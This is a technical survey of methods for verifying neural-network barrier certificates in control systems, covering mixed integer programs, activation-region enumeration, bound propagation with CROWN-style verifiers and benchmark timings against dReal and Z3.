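With two hidden layers, each term of the gradient contains a product of two such variables, one from each layer. SyntheBC, a tool by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, represents the gradient by a vector v with quadratic constraints and optimises v·f(x) over the states where B = 0. The commercial solver Gurobi can search for the global optimum of such a quadratic problem. A third hidden layer would put three variables in each product, which is one reason SyntheBC uses exactly two hidden layers.

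The dynamics must also fit this format. A sine or an exponential does not, so each nonlinear function is enclosed between piecewise linear lower and upper bounds. For x^2 on the interval from 0 to 1, cut into N equal pieces, the straight line joining the ends of each piece lies at most 1/(4N^2) above the curve, which is 0.25 with one piece and 0.0025 with ten. More pieces mean more cases, because the program must record which piece x is on. The check is then exact for the network but not for the dynamics. A proof is still valid if the bounds are correct, but the solver may report a violation based on a value of f that the system never takes.

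Gurobi returns the best value found, p, and an upper bound ξ on its relative error. SyntheBC accepts a condition if p has the right sign and ξ < 1, because the true optimum is then less than |p| away from p and must have the same sign. For example, if p = 0.2 and ξ = 0.5, the true optimum lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The solver can therefore stop long before finding the exact optimum. The rule cannot settle a condition whose true optimum is zero, because any nonzero p then has a relative error of 1. If a condition fails, SyntheBC adds samples around the violating state and trains again.

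Zhao and colleagues tested SyntheBC on three hybrid and eight continuous systems with up to 12 state variables, some of which included roots, exponentials or trigonometric functions. One two-variable example used hidden layers of 20 and 16 neurons, and each of its training sets started with 100,000 random samples. They report that SyntheBC scaled better than both an SOS method with polynomials up to degree 8 and the earlier networks with Bent ReLU.

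In *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems Using Neural Networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022) consider systems whose controller is also a neural network. They again train a network as the barrier certificate and reduce its verification to a group of mixed integer programs. If the controller uses ReLU, the same four inequalities can encode its neurons, although each undecided neuron doubles the number of possible cases. Their tool, NetBC, checks an over-approximation of the Lie derivative, so it can reject a valid certificate. They report that NetBC is more effective and scalable than the existing method based on polynomial certificates.

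Both tools check a system whose controller is already fixed. Li and colleagues add that mixed integer methods suit only relatively shallow, piecewise linear networks and scale poorly because they make little use of parallel computation on graphics processors.

### Why corners matter

The safety theorem behind SyntheBC assumes that B is differentiable, but a ReLU network has corners where its gradient jumps. This matters little when the controller is fixed. At y = 0, both a = 0 and a = 1 satisfy the four inequalities, so the solver checks the derivative condition for the gradients on both sides. A short step from the corner in the direction of the velocity stays within one adjoining region, and B cannot fall there if the condition holds for that region's gradient.

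The situation changes when the controller is still free to choose the input. Zhang and colleagues give the example

x1' = x1 + u, x2' = −x1 + 5x2,

with no limit on u and with the disc of radius 3 as the safe set. The candidate is B = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, which a network can represent exactly with four ReLU neurons whose inputs are x1, −x1, x2 and −x2. The set where B ≥ 0 is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin, well inside the safe set.

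The diamond is not invariant, even though every smooth piece of B passes the usual test. On each of the four pieces, the gradient of B is (±1, ±1), so ∇B·g is 1 or −1, and a large enough input of the right sign can make B increase at any state where the gradient exists. At the top corner (0, 1), where the gradient does not exist, x2' = 5 whatever the input is, so the state moves up and out of the diamond.

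The two sides of the corner require conflicting inputs. At (0.01, 0.99), keeping B from falling requires u ≤ −4.95, and at (−0.01, 0.99) it requires u ≥ 4.97. On the right-hand edge, the controller can keep the state in the diamond only by pushing it left as it rises, which brings it to the corner, where no input works. States far from the corner also fail, because x2' is positive wherever x2 > 1/5 inside the diamond, so x2 keeps growing until the state leaves. A test on random samples would almost certainly miss the problem, because the corner is a single point.

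Requiring one input that works for all adjoining pieces would rule out this example, but it would also reject valid functions. One such function is B = 1 + |x1| − x2 for the system x1' = u, x2' = 1. At the corner (0, 1), the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 1 and the left-hand piece requires u ≤ −1, so no input satisfies both. But u = 1 keeps the system safe, because it moves the state to the right, where only the right-hand piece applies.

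### A necessary and sufficient condition

Zhang and colleagues derived a condition that distinguishes these two cases. Let a now be a whole activation pattern, with aj = 1 if neuron j is on. On the region with pattern a, the network is an affine function B = W(a)·x + r(a), and the input to neuron j is yj = wj(a)·x + rj(a). At a state on a border between regions, some neurons have yj = 0, so several patterns apply.

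The set where B ≥ 0 can be kept invariant if and only if, at every boundary state x, there are a fitting pattern a and an allowed input u for which the velocity v = f(x) + g(x)u satisfies

- wj(a)·v ≥ 0 for every neuron with yj = 0 and aj = 1;
- wj(a)·v ≤ 0 for every neuron with yj = 0 and aj = 0;
- W(a)·v ≥ 0.

The first two inequalities mean that the velocity points into the chosen region or along its border. The third means that B does not decrease there. Away from the corners, no yj is zero, so only the third inequality remains, and it is Nagumo's condition. The proof applies the general form of Nagumo's theorem, which requires the velocity to lie in the tangent cone, the directions that do not leave the set to first order.

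At the top of the diamond, choosing the right-hand region requires v1 ≥ 0 and −v1 − 5 ≥ 0, which is impossible, and the left-hand region fails in the same way. The patterns with both x1 neurons on or both off fit only states with x1 = 0 and require v1 = 0 and −5 ≥ 0, so they fail too. For B = 1 + |x1| − x2, the right-hand region with u = 1 satisfies all the conditions.

Most corners need not be a problem. Zhang and colleagues trained another network for the system in the diamond example and examined a corner at (−0.19, 2.91), where four regions meet. ∇B·g is negative in all four regions (about −0.046, −0.053, −0.025 and −0.033), so any sufficiently large negative input works in all of them.

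### Checking the boundary region by region

The derivative condition applies only where B = 0, because a continuous trajectory cannot leave the set anywhere else. Most regions therefore don't need to be checked. For a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 neurons, which can have up to 211 regions, Zhang and colleagues found 13 on the boundary.

The first step divides the state space into boxes and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on B in each, using the linear relaxation from bound propagation. If both bounds have the same sign, the box cannot contain a state where B = 0, so the algorithm discards it.

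The second step lists the activation patterns in each remaining box. Interval arithmetic shows which neurons can change sign there, and the patterns differ only in those neurons. In a small box around the top of the diamond, the neurons for x2 and −x2 are fixed and the two for x1 are undecided, which leaves four patterns instead of 16. For each pattern, a linear program checks whether the box contains a state with that pattern and B = 0. The algorithm also lists the groups of regions that meet on the boundary.

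The third step searches each region and each intersection for a state where no allowed input works, meaning that every allowed input fails. The quantifier "for every allowed input" makes control barrier functions awkward for SMT solvers. When the input limits are linear inequalities, Zhang and colleagues remove this quantifier with Farkas' lemma. The lemma is that a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some nonnegative combination of them gives a contradiction.

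For example, suppose x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and B = 2 − |x|. At x = 2, the derivative condition requires u ≤ −2, while the input limit gives −u ≤ 1. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, so no input satisfies both. The general program searches jointly for a state and the multipliers that combine the inequalities into such a contradiction. It is usually nonlinear because f and g depend on the state.

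The check is simpler when the inputs are unlimited, because a region can then fail only at a state where W(a)·g = 0 and W(a)·f < 0. If g is also constant, any region where W(a)·g is nonzero passes without solving an optimization program, and if f is linear, a linear program can check the remaining regions. An intersection passes immediately if one input works for all the regions that meet there, or if W(a)·f ≥ 0 in all of them, since the input can then be zero.

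The region-by-region check does not depend on a particular controller, which prevents some false rejections. In an aircraft obstacle-avoidance problem, dReal rejected a 32-neuron network because the chosen controller gave a Lie derivative of −1.30 at one state. With zero input, the Lie derivative at that state is 0.0095, so the state does not rule out safety. The network passed the region-by-region check.

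The set where B ≥ 0 must also lie inside the safe set, and checking this only on the boundary can miss an obstacle. If the obstacle is a small disc in the middle of the set, every boundary state is safe although the set contains the obstacle. Evaluating B at one state in each connected piece of the unsafe set catches such cases. If B is negative at that state, the piece cannot extend into the set without crossing B = 0, where the boundary check would detect it.

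The number of boundary regions grows quickly with the number of state variables. It also grows with the size of the network. For a spacecraft model with six variables, a network with three hidden layers of 8 neurons had 270 boundary regions, and one with three layers of 32 had 207,405. For the larger network, finding the regions took 87% of a total run time of almost four hours.

### Fewer regions, found faster

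*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the enumeration by following the boundary. It starts with one state where B is positive and one where B is negative. B must be zero somewhere on the line between them, so sampling this line leads to a first boundary region. The algorithm then switches one neuron at a time. One linear program tests whether the new activation pattern belongs to a neighbouring region, and another tests whether that region contains a state with B = 0. The search continues from each region found until no new ones appear.

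A network of 32 neurons has about 4.3 billion on-off patterns, but each region has at most 32 candidate neighbours. With 627 boundary regions, the walk tests about 20,000 candidate neighbours. The walk follows one connected piece of the boundary, so the user must repeat it if the initial or unsafe set has several separate parts.

SEEV also trains networks to have fewer boundary regions. It clusters the training samples near B = 0 and penalises differences between the activation patterns within each cluster. The penalty uses a smooth approximation because a neuron's on/off state is not differentiable. The table shows the number of boundary regions for different penalty weights.

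| System | Hidden layers | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance, 3 variables | 4 of 16 neurons | 156 | 170 | 147 | 64 |
| Spacecraft, 6 variables | 2 of 8 neurons | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 |
| Spacecraft, 6 variables | 4 of 8 neurons | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 |
| Spacecraft, 6 variables | 2 of 16 neurons | timed out | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 |

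The fraction of the safe region covered did not change for the two spacecraft networks with 8 neurons per layer. For obstacle avoidance, the strongest penalty raised coverage by up to 5.5% in some networks and lowered it by 6.3% in another. A weight of 1 sometimes increased the number of regions.

The third way SEEV saves time is by ordering its tests. It first checks that the set lies inside the safe set, then checks the regions and finally the intersections. It tries sufficient conditions that are quick to check before solving a nonlinear program, and passes the hard cases to dReal. On a spacecraft network with four layers of 8 neurons, the whole check took 60 seconds, compared with 299 seconds for the 2023 algorithm. On a linear system with eight variables and four layers of 16 neurons, it took 22 seconds, while the older algorithm had not finished after three hours. Zhang and colleagues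 still describe systems with more variables as challenging, and exact verification of networks without ReLU as an open problem.

### Several simple barrier functions in place of one

A network may need many regions because the safe set has a complicated shape. Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, cover such a shape with several simple sets, each with its own polynomial barrier function hp, and switch between them. The system is safe while at least one hp is nonnegative, or equivalently, while the largest hp is nonnegative. The function 1 + |x1| − x2 has this form because it is the larger of 1 + x1 − x2 and 1 − x1 − x2. Jiang and Clark require the controller to satisfy only one constraint at a time, whereas some earlier methods required it to satisfy several where the sets meet, which is impossible at the corner of this example.

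Their condition is that at every state x in the union, some p and some input u strictly inside its limits satisfy

hp(x) ≥ 0 and ∇hp·(f + gu) + κhp ≥ ε,

where κ and ε are positive constants. Switching raises a new difficulty, since a controller could switch infinitely often in a finite time. Their first strategy prevents this with two thresholds. The controller may abandon its current function only when the largest achievable value of the left side has dropped to a low threshold, and only for a function whose value is at least a higher one. The state must travel some minimum distance for the value to fall from the higher threshold to the lower. Its speed is bounded, so only finitely many switches fit into any finite time.

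The verification again uses Farkas' lemma to express the condition that no suitable input exists as a set of equations and inequalities. These are polynomial if the dynamics are, so an SOS program can prove that no state satisfies them. In the experiments, the union gave a larger safe region than single polynomials of high degree. The method replaces one complicated function with several of low degree, but each check is still a semidefinite program, which limits the number of variables it can handle.

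## How does bound propagation check a neural barrier function?

Bound propagation computes guaranteed bounds on the barrier conditions instead of searching exactly over activation regions. The verifier computes these bounds over one cell of the state space at a time and splits any cell where the bounds are inconclusive.

### Origins in image classification

The method comes from research on image classifiers. Changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice can change the label a network gives it, so researchers wanted proofs that no change up to a given size has this effect. Reluplex, an SMT solver published in 2017, solves such problems exactly for ReLU networks by separating the cases where a neuron is on or off. CROWN, published in 2018, computes linear bounds instead. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, but the bounds may be too loose to decide the question.

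Two extensions tightened the bounds. Alpha-CROWN tunes the lines that bound each neuron's output, and beta-CROWN splits individual neurons into cases. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues present, combines both and also splits cells. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cells at once.

### Linear bounds on a ReLU network

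Take the neuron from the mixed integer example, whose input y lies between −1 and 3. Its output z = max(0, y) lies below the straight line through (−1, 0) and (3, 3), and above the line αy for any α between 0 and 1:

αy ≤ z ≤ ¾(y + 1).

The upper line is the same bound that the mixed integer program gives when a can be fractional. A neuron that is always on or always off needs no approximation.

To bound a whole network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing neurons with lines until only the input remains. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line where a neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. Consider

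F(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, x + 2) + 2, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The input to the first neuron lies between −1 and 3. The second neuron is always on, so its output is x + 2. Substituting both gives

F(x) ≥ α(2x + 1) − (x + 2) + 2 = (2α − 1)x + α.

With α = 0, this lower bound is −x, which falls to −1 at x = 1. With α = 1, it is x + 1, which falls to 0 at x = −1. With α = ½, the x terms cancel and leave ½, which is the true minimum of F. Alpha-CROWN searches for good values of α.

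Interval arithmetic gives only −1 for this network, because it treats the two neurons as independent. Backward substitution keeps x in both terms, so the terms can partly cancel. In a deeper network, the verifier also needs the input range of every hidden neuron, which it can find by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers.

Beta-CROWN would split the first neuron into two cases. When 2x + 1 ≤ 0, the neuron is off and F = −x. Minimising −x over the whole interval would again give −1, because this ignores the condition 2x + 1 ≤ 0. Beta-CROWN accounts for the condition by adding β(2x + 1) to −x, for some β ≥ 0. This term is never positive in this case, so F ≥ −x + β(2x + 1), and β = ½ gives the bound F ≥ ½. The other case works the same way.

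### What a barrier function adds

Bounds on the network's output are enough to show that B is negative outside the safe set. The derivative condition, ∇B·f + sup[∇B·g u] + alpha(B) ≥ 0, is harder to check because it also requires bounds on the network's gradient, on the products of that gradient with f and g, and on the effect of the best available input. Vertovec and colleagues bound each term from below by an affine function of the state and add these bounds.

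Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers for neural control barrier functions handled only ReLU networks, whose gradients are easier to compute. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that passes bounds through the network's gradient and on to the Lie derivative. The bounds are symbolic, meaning they are expressions in the state instead of fixed numbers. Vertovec and colleagues extended the approach to other activation functions, including tanh and sigmoid.

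### Bounds on the gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of the layers' Jacobian matrices. Each Jacobian is the layer's weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of the matching neuron's activation function. The weights are fixed, so only the slopes need bounds.

For tanh, the slope is 1 − tanh^2(y). It falls from 1 at y = 0 to 0.42 at y = 1. Vertovec and colleagues enclose it between two parallel lines, which on this interval are

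1 − 0.58y and 1.09 − 0.58y.

At any given y, the lines are only 0.09 apart, compared with 0.58 for the constant bounds 0.42 and 1. When a ReLU's input can change sign, its slope jumps between 0 and 1, and the method uses those two constants as bounds.

In a network with several hidden layers, slopes from different layers multiply each other. McCormick relaxation provides linear bounds on such products. Suppose p lies between pl and pu, and q lies between ql and qu. Then (p − pl)(q − ql) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives

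pq ≥ ql p + pl q − pl ql.

The upper limits give a second lower bound in the same way:

pq ≥ qu p + pu q − pu qu.

Combining the lower limit of one variable with the upper limit of the other gives two upper bounds. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and Vertovec and colleagues use the plain average in their experiments.

For example, if two slopes p and q both lie between 0.4 and 1, then at p = q = 0.7 the lower bound on their product is 0.40, while the true product is 0.49. Halving both ranges around the same midpoint reduces the gap from 0.09 to 0.0225, which is why small cells give much better bounds.

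Vertovec and colleagues begin with the Jacobian of the last layer and multiply in one earlier layer at a time, relaxing every product. At each stage the bounds are affine functions of the inputs to the current layer's neurons. The lines that bound the activation functions connect one layer to the next. These lines are already available from bounding B itself, so the method does not need an additional forward pass, unlike an earlier technique that also used McCormick relaxation for gradients.

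### Dynamics and inputs

Bound propagation also requires linear bounds on nonlinear dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues take a first-order Taylor expansion around the centre of the cell and use the second derivatives to bound the remainder. For sin θ with θ between 0 and 0.5, the expansion is the tangent line at 0.25. The second derivative, −sin θ, lies between −0.48 and 0, so the sine is never above the tangent and at most ½ · 0.48 · 0.25^2 = 0.015 below it.

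If f has no explicit formula, a bound on how fast it can change is enough to construct linear bounds on it. If f is a neural network, bound propagation gives these linear bounds. Another McCormick relaxation then combines the bounds on ∇B and f into a linear lower bound on ∇B·f.

Let v = ∇B·g be the coefficient of a single input u with |u| ≤ 1, and suppose v lies between vl and vu on the cell. The verifier has to show that some allowed input works, so it can try the two limits, u = 1 and u = −1. The first contributes at least vl and the second at least −vu, because negating v reverses its bounds. If v lies between 0.2 and 0.5, then u = 1 contributes at least 0.2. If v lies between −0.1 and 0.3, neither limit guarantees a positive contribution, so the cell passes only if the other terms are large enough.

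When there are several inputs, each with its own limits, Vertovec and colleagues compute each input's contribution separately and add them. Li and colleagues instead take the maximum over all corners of the input set, which also works when the set has sloping sides.

ReLU networks can cause a problem that splitting cells does not solve. One example is the earlier function B = 1 + |x1| − x2, which is valid for the system x1' = u, x2' = 1, now with |u| ≤ 1. In any cell with the corner (0, 1) in its interior, the coefficient of u ranges from −1 to 1, so the input's guaranteed contribution is zero. The drift term is −1, so the lower bound stays near −1 however small the cell is. The exact condition of Zhang and colleagues accepts this function because it considers each side of the corner separately. The experiments of Vertovec and colleagues used only tanh networks, which have no corners.

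### The running example

The worked example shows how much the bounds improve with splitting. The inequality to prove is

1 + x1^2 − 2 x1 x2 + x2^2 ≥ 0,

and the starting cell is the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. It contains the whole disc B ≥ 0.

A square such as x1^2 lies above each of its tangents, so the tangent at the midpoint 0 gives the lower bound x1^2 ≥ 0. The two McCormick upper bounds on x1 x2 are 1 + x1 − x2 and 1 − x1 + x2, which average to 1. The lower bound on the left side is therefore 1 + 0 − 2 + 0 = −1. This bound is inconclusive, although the true minimum is 1.

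The verifier now splits the square into four quadrants. Where both variables lie between 0 and 1, the tangents at the midpoint ½ give x1^2 ≥ x1 − ¼ and x2^2 ≥ x2 − ¼. The McCormick upper bounds on x1 x2 are x1 and x2, whose average gives −2 x1 x2 ≥ −x1 − x2. The sum is

1 + (x1 − ¼) − (x1 + x2) + (x2 − ¼) = ½.

In the quadrant where x1 ≤ 0 ≤ x2, the tangents are −x1 − ¼ and x2 − ¼, and one of the McCormick bounds is x1 x2 ≤ 0. The sum is ½ − x1 + x2, which is at least ½. Averaging the two McCormick bounds would give only −½ here, so the best choice of bound depends on the cell. The remaining quadrants follow by symmetry, so the proof needs four cells.

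Interval arithmetic needs more cells. On the quadrant where both variables lie between 0 and 1, it combines the smallest squared values, 0, with the largest product, 1, and again gives −1. When both variables lie between ½ and 1, the bound is still −½. The proof succeeds only with cells of width ¼ near the corner (1, 1), and it takes 16 cells for the full square.

The four-cell proof also benefits from the expanded formula, which is not available for a network. A neural verifier bounds ∇B, f and B separately and then combines the bounds. The last column of the table shows the results of this approach for the example, using averaged McCormick bounds.

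| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Intervals | Linear bounds, expanded formula | Linear bounds, separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 | ½ | −1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | ½ | −2 |
| ½ to 1 | ½ to 1 | −½ | ⅞ | ½ |

The separate bounds are looser because they approximate the 2x1^2 in the Lie derivative and the −x1^2 in alpha(B) individually and add both errors. The expanded formula combines these terms into a single x1^2. The proof still needs only 16 squares of width ½.

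On a square of width w centred on the line x1 = x2, the bound is 1 − w^2/2 for the expanded formula and 1 − 2w^2 for the separate parts. Halving w therefore reduces the error to a quarter in both cases.

### Accepting, rejecting and splitting cells

Vertovec and colleagues use simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) as cells. An affine function on a simplex takes its smallest value at a vertex, so with n state variables the verifier has to evaluate each bound at only n + 1 points.

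For each simplex, the verifier first computes bounds on B. If the upper bound is negative throughout the simplex, neither condition can fail there and no further checking is needed. If B may be nonnegative, the simplex must lie in the safe set and the lower bound on the derivative expression must be nonnegative. If the bounds neither prove nor refute the conditions on a simplex, the verifier cuts it in two across its longest edge. Vertovec and colleagues chose simplices over boxes because the derivative condition usually couples several variables, which makes cuts parallel to the axes less effective. In their experiments, the smallest simplices were where B or the derivative expression was close to zero.

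The same calculation can refute a candidate if the verifier uses the opposite bounds. For example, B = 4 − x1^2 failed earlier for the system x1' = −x1 + x2, x2' = −x2. With alpha(B) = B, the derivative expression is x1^2 − 2 x1 x2 + 4. On the cell where x1 lies between 1.8 and 1.9 and x2 between 2.9 and 3, B is at least 0.39 and the expression is at most −2.83, so every state in the cell is a counterexample that a learner can use for further training.

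The verifier cannot verify some valid barrier functions. One example is B = 1 − x1^2 − x2^2 for the system x1' = x2, x2' = −x1 − x2, for which dReal reported a false violation. With alpha(B) = B, the derivative expression is 1 − x1^2 + x2^2, which is nonnegative throughout the disc but zero at (1, 0) and negative just outside. A cell with that point in its interior contains states where B is positive and states where the expression is negative, so neither bound can settle it. The verifier keeps splitting such cells until it runs out of time, then reports "unknown". A small positive margin in the condition prevents this.

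### The same check in alpha-beta-CROWN

Vertovec and colleagues wrote a program for barrier functions, whereas Li and colleagues use a general verifier that accepts any function built from supported operations, such as additions, products, sines and activation functions. The user writes B, the dynamics and the controller as ordinary code in PyTorch, a common neural network library. The verifier represents this code as a graph of elementary steps.

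To compute the gradient of B, the software adds nodes to the graph that apply the chain rule, much as a training program does. It then propagates linear bounds through the new nodes in the same way as through the old ones. Users can run existing dReal scripts by changing one import statement.

The verifier accepts only boxes as its starting region, but the barrier condition applies on the curved set C where B ≥ 0. An attempt to prove the derivative inequality on the entire box would often fail, even for a valid B. Li and colleagues therefore ask for a proof that, at every state in the box, B < 0 or the derivative expression is nonnegative. The box must contain all of C, because the proof covers a trajectory only while it stays in the box.

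The program first searches for a violating state by gradient descent from many starting points, which can quickly reject a poor candidate. It then computes bounds for the whole box. If these are inconclusive, it splits the box and keeps searching for violations in the smaller boxes.

The simplest rule is to split the longest side. Another rule multiplies each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear lower bound and splits the side with the largest product. If the sides have lengths 2 and 1 and the coefficients are 0.1 and 3, the products are 0.2 and 3, so the program splits the shorter side, which has more influence on the bound. Li and colleagues usually prefer this second rule but note that it does not always help.

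Further extensions reduce the number of splits. GenBaB applies the neuron splitting of beta-CROWN to other nonlinear operations. Clip-and-Verify uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a box that cannot contain a counterexample. In the running example, on the square where both variables lie between ½ and 1, the tangents at ¾ show that B can be nonnegative only where x1 + x2 ≤ 1.42. Since x2 is at least ½, the program can lower the upper limit of x1 from 1 to 0.92, and likewise for x2.

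### Training networks that are easier to verify

A network that satisfies the conditions may still be slow to verify if its bounds are loose. Training on counterexamples does little to tighten them, because a sampled state stops contributing to the loss as soon as it satisfies the condition. SEEV addressed a similar problem for exact verification by penalising networks with many activation regions.

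*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control* (2024) puts the verifier's bounds into the training loss. The bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent can improve them directly. Each cell i has a lower bound Li on the expression that must be nonnegative. The loss is the average of max(0, −Li) over the current cells, which is zero exactly when the bounds prove the condition on every cell.

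If a cell's bound stays negative despite training, the program splits the cell and adds the parts to the training set. It can also penalise individual counterexamples, as the counterexample-guided loop does.

In a comparison involving Lyapunov functions for a planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that this method produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. A barrier function has the same kind of derivative condition, so the same loss can be used, but the speedup may differ.

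### Why the number of cells grows so quickly

Network size mainly affects the time per cell and the tightness of the bounds. The number of state variables affects how many cells the verifier needs, just as it affects how many boxes dReal needs.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove a worst-case limit on the number of cells. Suppose that the expression to be checked changes at a rate of at most K, the starting region is a cube of side 1 with n dimensions, and the verifier must locate the minimum to within δ. The number is then at most proportional to

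(√n K/δ)^n.

With K = 1 and δ = 0.1, this formula gives 200 for two variables, 160,000 for four and about 4 × 10^11 for eight.

Adaptive splitting usually needs far fewer cells than the worst case, because cells can remain large where the inequality holds by a wide margin. It also discards cells where B is negative. But even covering only the boundary B = 0 would lower the exponent by just one, as with dReal. A graphics processor makes the check much faster, but a few additional variables can cancel this speedup.

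Higher-order bounds can be tighter on each cell, which reduces the number of cells the verifier needs. Wei and colleagues compare three ways to bound a function on a box. The first uses only the function's value at the centre and its greatest rate of change. The second also uses the gradient at the centre and a bound on the second derivatives. The third adds the second derivatives at the centre and a bound on the third derivatives. The verifier keeps the tightest of the three results.

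In the running example, the second method gives a tighter lower bound than the first. On the quadrant where both variables lie between 0 and 1, the expression 1 + (x1 − x2)^2 is 1 at the centre. Its gradient has a length of at most 2√2, and the corners are √½ from the centre, so the first method gives a lower bound of 1 − 2√2 · √½ = −1. The gradient at the centre is zero and the curvature is at most 4 in any direction, so the second method gives 1 − ½ · 4 · ½ = 0, which is just enough to prove the inequality.

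For a network, the difficulty is finding tight bounds on the derivatives. The expression being checked already contains the network's gradient, so bounding the expression's second derivatives requires a bound on the network's third derivatives. Wei and colleagues train networks whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, apart from one overall scale factor. For these networks, the bound on the second derivatives grows linearly with the number of layers, and the bound on the third derivatives grows quadratically. In a test with random weights, the corresponding bound for ordinary networks grew much faster.

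This restriction makes the networks less flexible. The limit on overall scale is not serious for a Lyapunov function, which remains valid when multiplied by a positive constant. The same is true of a barrier function with alpha(B) = γB, although Wei and colleagues applied their method only to Lyapunov functions. Their algorithm also stops and reports success when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum are within δ of each other, so it may accept a condition that is violated by up to δ.

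### Reusing one barrier function for many obstacles

A proof usually applies to one arrangement of obstacles, so moving an obstacle means repeating the training and the verification. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) train a single network on coordinates relative to one obstacle, such as the distance and the speed of approach. The controller then uses one copy of the network for each obstacle on the map.

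A proof in relative coordinates also holds for the full system if those coordinates and the input determine how the coordinates will change. If the change also depends on other information, the proof must cover every value that information could take. The input may depend on that information too, because the controller knows the full state.

A planar aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it down, while from above it can use its engine. Coordinates that omit the direction of the obstacle do not distinguish these two situations. Bhave and Khound trained one network with such coordinates and another that included the direction. They then started both networks' controllers from 65 states below an obstacle where braking alone would have prevented a collision. The first network's controller collided in 16 cases and the second's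 in 5.

For the verification, Bhave and Khound used CROWN bounds on small boxes in relative coordinates. Their simplest system is a point moving in a plane with limited acceleration, described by four coordinates. The bounds certified the derivative condition on 35.1% of randomly placed boxes with sides of 0.1, and on 99.6% when the sides were 0.00125. Covering the whole region would take about 3 million boxes of the larger size or 10^14 of the smaller one. Adaptive splitting would need far fewer, but they only estimated the certified share from a sample of boxes.

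A complete check of this network would also have failed, because the condition held at only 99.956% of sampled points and no verifier can certify a cell that contains a violation. For the planar aircraft, the certified share was 97.2% with boxes a quarter of that size. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the condition was checked only at individual states. The safety argument also assumes that one input can satisfy the conditions for all obstacles at once.

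## What happened when the methods were run on the same problems?

In published tests, the SMT solver dReal is about as fast as specialised verifiers on small networks. On larger networks, dReal often fails to finish within hours, while the specialised methods take seconds or minutes and are limited mainly by the number of state variables. Most of this evidence comes from two experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared dReal and Z3 with their exact region-by-region check in 2023, and Vertovec and colleagues compared dReal with bound propagation in 2025.

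### Region enumeration against dReal and Z3

Zhang and colleagues used a desktop computer with an Intel i7-12700 processor, 32 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 3080 graphics card. They translated the networks into formulas for dReal and Z3 with software from Fossil. Their main test was the Darboux system,

x1' = x2 + 2x1 x2, x2' = −x1 + 2x1^2 − x2^2,

which must avoid every state with x1 + x2^2 ≤ 0. It has no control input. The time limit was three hours, and all the networks in the table used ReLU and were valid.

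| Neurons per hidden layer | Boundary regions | Region enumeration (seconds) | dReal (seconds) | Z3 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 0.43 | 0.36 | over 3 hours |
| 32 | 20 | 0.27 | 1.27 | over 3 hours |
| 64 | 47 | 2.02 | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |
| 1,024 | 548 | 108 | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |
| 10, 10 | 4 | 0.47 | 7.70 | 15.8 |
| 16, 16 | 26 | 2.23 | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |
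| 512, 512 | 1,150 | 620 | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |

dReal was slightly faster on the smallest network. Going from 32 neurons to 64 then raised its time by a factor of more than 8,000, while region enumeration took about seven times as long. Z3 finished only once, on the network with two layers of 10 neurons. It did not finish on the single layer of 20, which has the same number of neurons but more than three times as many boundary regions.

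Region enumeration spends nearly all its time finding the regions. For the network with 1,024 neurons, finding them took 107.6 seconds and checking them took 0.8 seconds.

The experiment also included a linear system with eight state variables. Region enumeration took 3.7 seconds for a network of 8 neurons and 35 seconds for one of 16, and neither solver finished. Z3 handled eight variables in the tests by Peruffo and colleagues, but B had a single linear piece there, compared with up to 256 pieces for a network of 8 ReLU neurons.

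### More state variables and more layers

Two harder systems had a control input. One has three state variables and models an aircraft flying at constant speed around a circular obstacle. The other has six state variables and models a spacecraft approaching a target. Zhang and colleagues raised the solvers' time limit to six hours.

| System | Neurons per hidden layer | Boundary regions | Finding regions (seconds) | Checking them (seconds) |
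|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 32 | 436 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| Aircraft | 128 | 5,695 | 170 | 15.6 |
| Aircraft | 32, 32 | 1,324 | 219 | 54.5 |
| Aircraft | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 11,730 | 18.2 |
| Spacecraft | 8, 8, 8 | 270 | 78.8 | 10.2 |
| Spacecraft | 16, 16, 16 | 32,937 | 1,262 | 501 |
| Spacecraft | 32, 32, 32 | 207,405 | 12,108 | 1,798 |

Neither solver finished on any of the aircraft networks. The results table lists both as not directly usable for the spacecraft. A likely reason is that the spacecraft's controller chooses each input by solving an optimisation problem, so there is no short formula that could represent the controller in the query.

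Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of state variables matters most for their method. Networks with one layer of 32 neurons had 20 boundary regions for the two-variable Darboux system and 436 for the three-variable aircraft system, and the total time rose from 0.27 to 7.35 seconds. The systems also differ in other ways, so the third variable may not account for the whole increase.

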